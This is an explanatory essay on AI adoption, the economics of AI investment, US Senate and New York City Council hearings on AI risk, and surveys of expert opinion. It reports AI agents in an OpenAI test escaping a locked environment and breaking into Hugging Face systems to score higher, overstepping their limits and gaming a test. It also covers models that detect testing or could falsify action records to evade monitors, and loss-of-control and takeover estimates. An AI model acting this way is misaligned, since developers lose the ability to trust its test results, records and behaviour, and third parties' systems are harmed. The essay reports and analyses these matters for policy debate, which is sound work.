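Most people assume that those who know more about AI will want to use it more. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that 64% to 74% of respondents in four small surveys predicted this. All 36 executives they questioned at a European insurance company would have aimed AI products at knowledgeable customers.

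The seven studies that followed mostly found the reverse. The first compared 27 countries and found that fewer people thought well of AI products in countries with more AI skills. When a country's skills score was twice as high, the average share of people who agreed with four favourable statements was about six percentage points lower, or about four points lower after allowing for how developed the country was. The other studies tested individuals' factual knowledge with multiple-choice questions. Among 234 US undergraduates, those who scored lower were more willing to have a chatbot write their assignments. The difference was modest, as students with eight more correct answers out of 25 were about 0.4 points less willing on a five-point scale. Of these students, 42% failed a check on whether they were reading the questions, but the result held without them.

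In a study of 1,000 people, those who knew less about AI feared its impact on humanity more and thought it less capable, yet were more interested in AI products. Tully and colleagues attribute this interest to awe, because a program that writes a love poem seems more magical to someone who does not know how it works. As this explanation predicts, people who knew less were keener to use AI for tasks that seem to need human qualities such as humour or emotion, while people who knew more were keener to use it for other tasks. But the researchers did not randomly assign some participants to take a course on AI, so the studies cannot show that learning about AI makes people want it less.

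The result is weakest for chatbots. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) reanalysed the one study of the seven that asked about actual past use, which covered 401 people and five kinds of tool. Combining the tools reproduced the original result. For image generators, scheduling tools, design services and health apps, the predicted chance of never having used a given tool rose from 50% among people with very low scores to 82% among those with very high ones. For writing assistants like ChatGPT, it rose only from 27% to 35%, a difference that could easily be chance. The link for writing assistants became statistically significant with the original study's control variables, so it may be real but small. Inouzhe Valdes chose to split the tools this way after the data were public, which makes the analysis less conclusive than a new study.

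Other research links higher AI literacy to greater acceptance. *Latent profiles of college students' AI literacy* cites several such studies and suggests that people who understand AI poorly come to distrust it. The findings probably conflict partly because the studies define AI literacy differently. The research linking literacy to acceptance includes the ability to use AI, and people who can use a tool well tend to accept it, whereas Tully and colleagues tested only what people knew. Ignorance may make unfamiliar products somewhat more appealing, but it doesn't explain the popularity of ChatGPT well, since ChatGPT kept spreading while Americans were hearing far more about AI.

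### How promises attract money

Why so much AI is available is a separate question from why individuals use it. The sociology of expectations, which studies how claims about a technology's future affect what people do now, offers an answer. The Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente described the mechanism in *Promising Technology* (1993). Researchers or companies promise that a technology will do something valuable, and funders who believe them provide money. The promise then becomes a requirement, because the recipients have to deliver what they said they would. Competitors who notice this have to decide whether staying out is too risky.

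Companies often cannot stay out of a new technology, even if they doubt its promise. Suppose a company thinks there is only a 20% chance that the technology will transform its market. Investing costs $10 million, and missing a real transformation would cost $100 million. Staying out has an expected cost of $20 million, so the company invests. Others see it invest and take the promise more seriously. Moore's law, the prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling about every two years, worked partly like this. Chip makers planned to meet it because they assumed their rivals would.

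Borup, Brown, Konrad and van Lente (2006), in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology*, argue that shared expectations help firms, researchers and governments to coordinate, and that early hopes are often too high and end in disappointment. Some witnesses have told Congress that AI is inevitable. Such claims may have the same effect as a promise, because they lead each listener to expect that everyone else will go ahead.

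Popular enthusiasm can't explain the AI rollout, because the share of Americans mainly excited about AI has halved since 2021 while use and investment have grown. Companies' expectations explain it better, since they are investing on the basis of what they expect customers to do rather than what customers already do. In late 2025, Mint reported that big technology firms would spend $5 trillion on AI infrastructure by 2030. By JPMorgan Chase's estimate, they would need about $650 billion a year in AI revenue to make that worthwhile. Their AI revenue was about $50 billion at the time, so it would have to grow thirteenfold, or roughly 67% a year for five years.

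Ordinary firms also adopted AI before seeing results. In the four-country survey, 69% of firms used it, although nine in ten had seen no effect on productivity. Executives expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, but 60% expected no effect. At least 29% of firms (69 + 60 − 100) must therefore use AI without expecting it to make them more productive by 2028. Some are presumably keeping up with competitors. In others, a few employees may simply be using a cheap chatbot.

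The expectations account is hard to prove wrong, because heavy spending on AI is consistent with both a self-fulfilling promise and an accurate forecast. Investors may have seen the models improving quickly and correctly predicted that they would go on improving. Firms' own forecasts have also been reasonable. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that about 9% of US firms planned at the start of 2025 to be using AI within six months, and that actual use at the end of June was in line with that.

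The other weakness is that the promises that raise money for data centres cannot make anyone use a chatbot. When Mint described the spending plans, it also described business adoption as stagnant. By then a third of American adults had tried ChatGPT, and the product's usefulness, rather than rivalry between companies, at least partly explains what they got out of it.

The expectations of investors and company leaders therefore explain the supply of AI, and much of its placement in search engines and offices, better than public enthusiasm does. Most voluntary use happens because people find AI useful to themselves. This matters for the effectiveness of warnings because most of the public is already worried, but a worried person who gives up a chatbot loses something useful and protects almost nobody. Similarly, if a company believes a warning and holds back alone, its competitors still have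 strong reasons to continue.

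## What have experts told Congress about AI, and how were they received?

A single user or company that holds back changes little, but a law could bind every company, so experts have taken their warnings to legislators. They have repeatedly testified that companies release AI faster than anyone understands it. In 2023, witnesses said that nobody knew how the models worked or how to test them properly. By 2026, the claim had shifted, and a former OpenAI researcher told senators that the companies were losing the ability to follow what their own AI systems did.

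### Releasing AI in order to understand it

The first hearing took place on 16 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy and technology, opened it by playing a speech that ChatGPT had written and a voice-cloning program had produced in his voice. Blumenthal and several colleagues said that Congress had acted too late on social media and must not do the same with AI, according to the printed record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

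Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University who had founded AI companies, made the claim most plainly when he said that even the makers of current systems did not entirely understand them and that nobody could guarantee they were safe. He thought the biggest scientific puzzle was how models generalise, meaning what they do with a request unlike anything in their training data. OpenAI had not said what data it used to train GPT-4, its best model at the time, so outsiders could not tell whether the model had worked out a right answer or memorised it.

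Marcus's evidence was a handful of incidents. A chatbot had accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a newspaper article that did not exist. Another seemed to have played a part in a suicide. A third advised a user posing as a 13-year-old girl on how to deceive her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man. These cases are good evidence that companies had released products with serious faults, but Marcus gave no figures on how common such faults were.

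Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended releasing AI systems as the way for understanding to catch up, and did not claim that it already had. He said OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for more than six months, but people also needed contact with AI while it was still weak, to find its limits and decide what rules it needed. Altman argued that building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once would go badly.

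This argument has some merit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives dangerous advice once in every million conversations. Testers who run 10,000 conversations would have about a 1% chance of seeing it, but over 100 million conversations with the public it would happen about a hundred times. Wide release would reveal the fault, but only by exposing users to it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival developer Anthropic, told the same subcommittee two months later that companies could not easily detect all of a system's bad behaviour without first deploying it broadly, "which is what creates the risk".

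Marcus wanted a safety review before wide release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires for medicines, involving independent scientists. This partly addresses Altman's argument, since a company can learn a good deal from a few thousand users before it has a hundred million. Small trials still miss very rare faults, which is presumably one reason Marcus also wanted an agency that could recall products already on the market.

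Altman also asked for substantial regulation. He proposed an agency that would license AI projects above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. He also wanted independent audits and tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape its developers' control. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, opposed a new agency. IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest ones. This approach lets a regulator judge a hiring tool by its results without understanding the model inside. It works less well for a general-purpose model, as the Democrat Mazie Hirono pointed out, because the same program that writes a joke can help with election fraud.

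The senators were friendly and somewhat bewildered. Richard Durbin, the Democrat who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies ever pleading to be regulated, but also remarked that the Senate's purpose was to slow things down. Lindsey Graham, a Republican, liked the idea of a licensing agency and spent several minutes pressing Montgomery on why IBM did not. Hirono said she could not imagine a licensing scheme for something as vast as AI. John Kennedy, a Republican, asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI and might rush to regulate it anyway, then demanded specific proposals in plain English. When Marcus suggested the FDA-style review, Kennedy said it was a good suggestion but that he was not sure he agreed with it.

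A legislator can mistake an expert's warning for a different one, as one exchange shows. Blumenthal read out a sentence in which Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman may have had jobs in mind. Altman replied about jobs. Marcus then pointed out that Altman had not said what his worst fear was, and Altman answered that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world". Blumenthal seems to have understood the point afterwards, since he opened the next hearing, ten weeks later, by talking about human extinction and self-replicating machines.

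### Tests that did not exist

Amodei testified at that hearing, on 25 July 2023, alongside two of the field's best-known academics, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Their testimony is in a second volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

Russell said that for most of AI's history, researchers had understood how the systems they built worked. In the past decade they had turned to training huge networks whose operating principles "remain a mystery". Developers did not even know what objectives a language model had picked up from imitating people. Russell recalled that designers of nuclear plants once had to show that a major core accident would happen no more than once in 10,000 years, and that the standard had since risen to once in 10 million. The designers could meet it because they understood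 the materials and the designs. He said AI developers were at the very beginning of that kind of understanding, while investors were putting roughly $10 billion a month into start-ups trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across the board.

Amodei's warning was more specific. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Some steps require knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks, and the models could already supply parts of it, though incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from the trend, Amodei saw a substantial risk that AI would supply all the missing knowledge within two to three years. The spoken statement gave this conclusion without the data, so senators largely had to trust it, but the timeframe made it easier to check than most warnings.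 Fourteen months later, another witness told the subcommittee that a new OpenAI model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. That was a step toward what Amodei had described, though helping an expert is much less alarming than helping a beginner.

Bengio told the senators that ChatGPT had surprised him and many colleagues. They had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away and now thought it could arrive within a few years or decades. He also said the right regulation might make a rogue AI perhaps a hundred times less likely. He called this his calculation but did not explain it, so it is best treated as a strong opinion.

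All three wanted testing and independent audits. Amodei also wanted money for measurement, including for the federal standards agency NIST, because he thought any regulator without good tests would be "a rubber stamp". Bengio also wanted licences, as much spending on safety as on making AI more capable, and an end to publishing the largest models for anyone to download and modify. Russell also wanted companies to be required to withdraw any model that broke certain rules, for instance by helping terrorists build a biological weapon, until they could show that this would never happen again.

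Russell's proposal most directly addresses the gap between releasing AI systems and understanding them. A company can hardly prove that a system will never repeat a mistake if it does not know why the system made it, so it would have to find out or build a system it did understand. Russell's list of offences that would trigger a recall included defaming real people. Chatbots were inventing accusations against law professors at the time, so a strict rule might have taken all of them off the market. Russell expected developers to say such behaviour was too hard to prevent, and told the committee this was no excuse.

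Blumenthal said he had concluded that the country needed a new agency that would also fund research into countermeasures. He noted that the safety promises seven companies had just made at the White House were vague and unenforceable. The other senators mostly asked about real harms that were already familiar, though AI offered new ways to cause them. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked about Google's stake in Anthropic, chip factories in Taiwan and badly paid workers in Kenya. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, asked about fake election videos and callers who clone a grandchild's voice. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, asked about privacy and royalties for musicians. Only Blumenthal spent much time on what to do if a system got out of control.

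### What insiders said about the companies' own checks

If nobody has a reliable science of AI safety, much depends on how carefully the companies behave. On 17 September 2024, the subcommittee questioned four people who had seen the companies' conduct from inside. Hendrix (2024) recorded the session in *Transcript* for the website Tech Policy Press.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, responded to the claim, often made by companies, that it is too early to regulate AI because the science is immature. She argued that if the science is immature, then the companies do not know how their systems work, when those systems will become smarter than people, or how to keep them from doing massive harm, and they are asking the public to trust them while they race each other for profit.

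Toner gave two examples of the race overriding caution, both already reported in the press. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint board to approve releases, but Microsoft launched GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the board's approval. Later, OpenAI launched a voice assistant the day before a Google event that might have upstaged it, and people inside the company complained that OpenAI had not been able to carry out its safety commitments fully. Neither example involves anyone getting hurt, but in the first, Microsoft bypassed a safety check meant to cover such releases.

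William Saunders, who had spent three years at OpenAI, mostly researching how people could understand and control AI systems, testified that for long periods weak security would have let him or hundreds of other employees steal the company's most advanced models. He said OpenAI often promised customers a release date before working out how much safety testing to do, and that his own team, which was supposed to find ways of controlling AI smarter than its supervisors, no longer existed. Saunders thought there was at least a 10% chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years. If nothing like that happens by late 2027, his estimate won't have been proved wrong, since an event with a 10% chance usually does not occur. He expected fast progress because OpenAI's new model had gone from failing to qualify for an international programming contest to gold-medal standard, which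 is easier to check than his estimate.

Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google and by then chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said AI developers do not know how a given piece of training data affects the finished model, whereas a baker knows roughly what an extra egg will do to a cake. She said the companies showed little interest in finding out. She was also sceptical of AGI as a goal and did not know what it would mean for a machine to have human-level intelligence. She preferred models built for particular tasks, because people can test those more rigorously.

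David Evan Harris, who had worked on election integrity and responsible AI at Facebook and its parent company, Meta, thought such differences mattered little for policy. At conferences with researchers who feared human extinction, he found that they wanted the same laws as he did: liability, licensing, registration and labels on AI-made content. Even the witnesses on his own panel agreed less than this suggests. Toner's six proposals included transparency rules, outside audits, liability and protection for whistleblowers, but no licences, and Mitchell mainly wanted research funding and disclosure. Some demands, such as slowing down research, also follow from a fear of losing control of AI but not from a worry about fake videos.

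By now Blumenthal and Hawley had a draft framework that contained much of what witnesses had asked for in 2023, including licences, an independent oversight body and legal liability. Harris and Saunders praised it. Yet sixteen months after the first hearing, Blumenthal could say only that he hoped to have the text of a bill very shortly. Klobuchar complained that two bills on AI in elections had cleared their committee and then stalled because Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, objected to them.

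At the hearing, Hawley asked Toner whether Altman had been accurate when he told the subcommittee in 2023 that OpenAI did extensive testing and got outside review before every release. Toner replied that one could accurately describe the company that way, but that the real question was how much testing and review was enough, and who decided. Legislators can hear accurate testimony and still learn very little about how safe a product is.

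The senators' limited understanding of AI came up again. Durbin said it was tough to regulate an entity whose decisions the government did not understand. Kennedy told the witnesses that the American people did not understand what the witnesses were saying, and that often he didn't either. Mitchell thought the government could hire people who understood AI, although companies were offering million-dollar pay packages. Toner knew several experts who wanted to work for the government but could not get through its hiring process.

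### Developers who barely read the code

Two years later, Hawley was chairing a different Senate subcommittee, on disaster management, which heard from Daniel Kokotajlo on 30 September 2026. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI forecaster who now runs a small research organisation. He made the most serious version of the claim about understanding in his opening statement, which he published two days later in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026). He said OpenAI and Anthropic were racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, and planned to get there by having AI do the research. He said AI already wrote almost all the code at such companies, and guessed there was about a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028.

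In 2023, experts had complained that people could not see inside the models they were building. Kokotajlo said that people were also losing track of the building process. He quoted Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who admitted that he barely looked at raw code anymore and struggled to engage deeply with the models' explanations of what they were doing.

Kokotajlo gave three reasons why companies would find it harder to notice an AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Models are increasingly able to detect when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere. Developers have learned a lot by reading the step-by-step reasoning that models write before answering, but this method is becoming less reliable. Models are also getting so good at hacking that they might be able to falsify the records of their actions.

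He could also point to a large incident of the kind he was warning about, which the witnesses of 2023 could not. During an internal OpenAI test, about a thousand AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face. According to Kokotajlo, the agents knew this was outside their assignment, even though they had done reasonably well on tests of whether they followed their developers' intentions. This is far stronger evidence than a chatbot's false accusation, because the test results had been reassuring and were wrong. OpenAI did find out, so the incident does not show that detection has already failed. Outsiders also cannot tell how typical it was, because there had been several incidents and METR, an independent evaluation group, was allowed to investigate only one, with six days on the premises.

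Kokotajlo asked for much more transparency and for a shift in how companies use their computing power. He said OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of it for AI research and development, and he suggested cutting that to about 10%. That would leave about 90% for everything else, such as serving customers and safety research, so a company could lower its prices while its research slowed. A company could evade the limit by relabelling research as product work. Kokotajlo proposed judging success by whether progress towards automated research slowed, which would be harder to cheat.

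The only account of Hawley's position in Kokotajlo's post is a comment by a viewer in Sydney, who wrote that Hawley considered clear legal liability for AI companies critical. The viewer also reported that Kokotajlo thought liability necessary but insufficient, because companies have so much to gain from being first and penalties come long after the harm. The comment is weak evidence, but it fits Hawley's record, since his first AI bill with Blumenthal, in 2023, was about letting people sue.

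Five days later, Kokotajlo repeated the warning to the New York City Council, this time under subpoena. The council was considering a package of AI bills and, for the first time since 2022, had called all 51 members to a hearing of this kind, according to Gioino (2026) in Fortune, *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September, told the council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path. He said AI now wrote most of the code at these companies and people no longer checked it very carefully. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three.

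OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not tell the council how big the risk was. Their representatives have legal reasons to avoid naming a figure, and not giving one does not amount to admitting that the risk is large. But a company that cannot estimate a risk also cannot show that it is small. The critics' figures of one in three and "more likely than not" are weak too, because they are personal judgements not derived from data. Neither side had an answer that a safety regulator could use under the nuclear standard Russell described.

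### Whose ideas prevailed?

Leach (2026) reads the earlier hearings much more critically in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*. She studied all six hearings on AI oversight that the Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, about 15 hours of testimony. She classified the witnesses by affiliation, sorted passages of one to six lines into themes, and found three beliefs that industry representatives expressed and senators took up.

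The first belief is that AI will bring tremendous benefits. Altman said AI could one day help cure cancer and tackle climate change, but that current systems could not. Blumenthal later listed both as productive uses of AI, without that qualification. The second belief is that AI is inevitable. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia said the genie was out of the bottle, and the Democratic senator Cory Booker used the same image. The third, which Leach calls AI nationalism, is that American companies must stay ahead of China and that strict regulation is un-American.

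Leach argues that these beliefs make present harms seem worth accepting and stricter regulation seem impossible. Her main example is from July 2023, when Blumenthal told experts who wanted to pause AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." Bengio and Russell, both sitting in front of him, had signed an open letter that year calling for a pause of at least six months. Leach concludes that neither Altman nor Blumenthal was willing to consider regulation that would slow AI down or limit the companies' power.

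The transcripts do not support a conclusion that broad. Both men backed a licence that an agency could revoke, which would be a considerable power over a company. Blumenthal's remark about a pause was a prediction, made in passing while he discussed how to train American workers. Still, Leach is right that the idea of a pause was not seriously considered. Blumenthal went straight on to compare AI to a gold rush and ask about foreign competitors. He had also called AI's development "inexorable" in his opening statement, which is probably better evidence for Leach's point than the line she chose.

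Leach also says that the participants "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry. In one place she gives the figure as ten of sixteen, but 21 people testified, and her own appendix gives these totals:

| Leach's label | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 |
| Technology industry and another field | 3 |
| Formerly technology industry | 2 |
| No industry label | 8 |

Of the 21 witnesses, 11 (52%) had current industry ties, or 8 (38%) if those with a second label are not counted as industry. Adding former employees to the 11 brings the total to 13, or 14 with Harris, whose years at Facebook and Meta the appendix omits. Industry was the largest group, but the higher totals include Marcus, Bengio, Toner and Saunders, who came to warn about AI, and it would be odd to count them as company spokespeople.

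Leach, a critic of AI hype, also criticizes the safety witnesses. She reasonably faults Russell for telling senators that AGI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion without explaining where the number came from. She calculates that this is 222 times the value of the US stock market. Her view that AI models copy and do not learn is harder to accept, given what Saunders reported about the programming contest and what the agents did at Hugging Face.

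An analysis by one coder can show that an idea was present, and anyone can check Leach's quotations against the transcripts, but it is much weaker evidence of how common the idea was. Leach gives no counts of passages, and nobody else sorted the same testimony independently to check her themes. She was also looking for beliefs shaped by industry, so she may have noticed other things less, such as open resistance to the China argument. Hawley invited Toner to explain why competition with China was no reason for Congress to do nothing, and Toner called the argument an all-purpose excuse. Russell thought people had slightly overstated the Chinese threat.

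Leach's method also cannot show that senators got their ideas from the witnesses. She quotes Durbin's remark about AI's "enormous" potential as an example of senators accepting industry claims, but he made it in his opening statement, before any witness had spoken. He may have got the idea from lobbyists, constituents or the news.

Senators also choose whom to hear. For *How Are Politicians Informed?* (2023), the political scientists Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You assembled data on 74,082 congressional hearings and 755,540 witnesses between 1960 and 2018. They relate a committee's choice of witnesses to what it wants from a hearing, its relations with the executive branch and its own level of expertise. Partisan considerations affect both how much committees rely on outsiders and which outsiders they invite.

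This makes it risky to treat a warm reception as a sign of influence. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted to regulate AI, and they invited people likely to explain why it needed regulating. Their choice of witnesses also mattered more than usual because there were so few. The AI hearings averaged three and a half witnesses, while Congress averaged about ten per hearing over those six decades, though a few enormous hearings may inflate that second figure. Experts have little control over whether a chair wants to hear from them, though they can have a good deal of influence once one does.

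The audience was small as well. The Senate Judiciary Committee recorded thirteen senators at the first hearing, where Altman testified, but only five in July 2023, when Bengio and Russell warned that people could lose control of AI. Many senators were flying back to Washington the day of the July hearing, and the other 95 could have read the testimony later, but only the five who attended had the chance to ask questions.

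## Why are expert warnings about AI discounted?

Most people in Washington have heard by now that AI might be dangerous, but many of them don't believe it, or not enough to act, and some of their reasons are good. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* (2025) reports that policymakers tend to dismiss fears of losing control of AI as overblown and speculative, and argues that for now they should give most of their time to more urgent risks. In April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders said there had been "no serious discussion" of the threat of extinction in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). This was a slight exaggeration, given the hearings of 2023.

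### Experts disagree

The newest large survey of the field is *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts, a research project, surveyed people in December 2024 who had published at leading AI venues, and released the results in September 2026. The survey asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Portfolio, a Hungarian business site, reports the results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The mean answer was 18% and the median 10%. Half of the researchers (51%) said at least 10%, a quarter (26%) said at least 25%, and a quarter said 1% or less. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Richard Hanania takes these results to mean that the field can't agree on anything.

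The median had been 5% in 2023, but opinion probably moved less than the change in the median suggests. Respondents tend to give round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them answer at least 10%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported that between 38% and 51% already gave an answer of at least 10% in 2023, depending on the wording of the question.

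There is also reason to doubt that such figures measure much. AI Impacts asked when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and the typical answer was 2042. The typical answer was 2098 when it asked the same question about machines being able to take over every occupation. Machines that can do every task can also do every job, so the 56-year gap means that the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded.

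Estimates of extinction risk from people who have worked at AI companies are hard to compare because they cover different periods and rest on different assumptions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three of them. Evan Hubinger, who heads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend), put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% but gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that there are no data behind such percentages. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for research that today's AI builds on, largely concedes this. He considers 10% within a decade a reasonable estimate but says nobody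 knows how to make one, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

Even a "catastrophe" in an expert warning can be less severe than the word suggests. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had more than a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe by 2030. But $100 billion in losses was enough to count as a catastrophe, and one severe hurricane can cost that much.

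*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is a mistake to treat researchers as forecasters. In a mid-2024 survey, the team asked 4,260 researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse and 9% misinformation. The 3% figure is weaker evidence against the warnings than it looks, because no worry got more than 11% and another 4% named alignment and control. A researcher can also think extinction has a 10% chance and still worry more about fraud, which is happening now. Response rates were low both in this survey and in the one by AI Impacts, where about 10% of those invited replied. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6%, but that includes people who started the questionnaire without finishing it, and only 5.3% finished.

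O'Donovan and colleagues see their results as support for *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that makes perhaps the fullest sceptical case. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. But they argue that once a model can do something, building products with it and getting people to use them still takes decades, because organisations change slowly and safety rules limit AI where mistakes could do serious harm. This gives society time to notice trouble. They also argue that an AI system's power depends on what people let it control as well as on its intelligence, so ordinary measures such as audits, monitoring and restricted access can keep people in charge. Because they think nobody can estimate the risk of catastrophe well, they want governments to prefer measures that help in many possible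 futures, such as stronger cyber defences. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few companies because that would concentrate power.

Only about a fifth of US firms were using AI in spring 2026, which partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case. But slow adoption offers the least protection inside AI companies, which can use a new model to help build the next one without waiting for customers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also describes how OpenAI agents escaped from a locked environment and broke into Hugging Face to score higher on a test. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that OpenAI needs better safeguards, which is roughly what they recommend. Still, their case depends on developers building safeguards that work, and OpenAI, one of the leading developers, had not done so.

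A simpler reply to the argument from disagreement is that disagreement about a very large risk is itself a reason for care. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Suppose a legislator thinks the risk is zero if the sceptics are right and 10% if the worried researchers are. The legislator can put the overall risk below 1% only by being more than 90% sure that the sceptics are right. That much confidence is hard to justify when half the field puts the risk at 10% or more.

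However, the reply does not show which measures to take, and the researchers disagree about that too. AI Impacts asked them what pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. A faster pace and a slower one each got 34%, and 29% chose the current pace. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that in an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, about 40% wanted to slow the most powerful models and another 16% wanted a temporary halt, but that sample is small and differs from the AI Impacts one. Researchers agreed much more about safety research, and 72% in the AI Impacts survey wanted more of it. A legislator can therefore fairly cite expert disagreement as a reason to oppose a pause, but hardly as a reason to oppose funding safety research.

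### The people giving the warnings have interests

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel introduced the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims and presents them as dangers. A critic who says that an app can control people's minds has accepted the maker's boast about how well it works. Vinsel was writing mainly about academics and other outside critics, but the idea also fits the charge that AI companies advertise their products by calling them dangerous. Nature's 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argues that the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to have one, which brings in investment and weakens the case for regulation.

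A company might also want rules that hurt its rivals. Suppose a licence cost $20 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of its revenue on the licence, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed a November 2026 plan from Anthropic's chief executive as "regulatory capture".

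Technology companies have previously welcomed regulation in a form harmless to them. Leach cites the legal scholar Ari Waldman, who looked at more than fifteen hearings of the Senate Commerce Committee between 2015 and 2020. At every one, industry executives presented privacy as users' choice and control, a definition that left the companies' data collection largely intact.

OpenAI's conduct does not fit very well with the charge that AI companies warn of danger to shut out rivals. It called for licensing in May 2023, but in 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required the developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans. In May 2025, Altman told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership. A company hoping to shut out competitors would have kept pressing for licensing. The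 charge that the warnings are advertising fits better, since general talk of danger costs a company much less than a binding rule might.

Anthropic is harder to classify. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recounts that in summer 2026 it did not sign an open letter in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Amodei said that Anthropic had never advocated banning such models, but he called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which one developer trains a cheaper model on a better model's answers. A crackdown might keep dangerous abilities from spreading, but it would also protect what Anthropic sells.

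Defenders of the warnings reply that people have given up jobs and money to speak. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to talk freely. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticise it, which put at risk shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. Doyle, a blogger, also cites Jan Leike, who led alignment at OpenAI and resigned in 2024 saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 intending to study poetry. Winnerman (2026), in *Welcome to the P(Doom) Economy*, a partisan newsletter, says that Jacob Coxon gave up stock options in September.

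Leike soon joined Anthropic, a direct competitor, so his resignation was a smaller sacrifice than Kokotajlo's. A public resignation can also bring fame and donors. At best, giving up money shows that someone is sincere, which is a good answer to the charge that their warnings are advertising but doesn't show that they are right.

Warnings are better evidence when they come from people with less commercial interest in AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that many of the experts who signed the extinction statement of May 2023 are independent of industry. AI Impacts thinks its survey underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, because those companies now publish less, yet half of its respondents put the risk at 10% or more. Academics may win grants when people think their field is important, but they could make it seem just as important by promising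 cures.

The sceptics have interests too. A company that faces regulation gains if legislators think the danger is overblown, and LeCun worked for Meta while it was giving away models that strict rules would have restricted. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind was more candid than most about her own interest, inviting viewers of a video interview to be suspicious because the company pays her, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Such interests are a good reason to look for independent confirmation, and there is a fair amount of it, at least for the claim that the risk is not negligible.

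### Earlier alarms seemed to come to nothing

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that continued whatever text a user typed, and withheld the full version for fear that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. Newspapers described the program as too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. By August, two graduate students had built a copy of the full model. OpenAI released the full version in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

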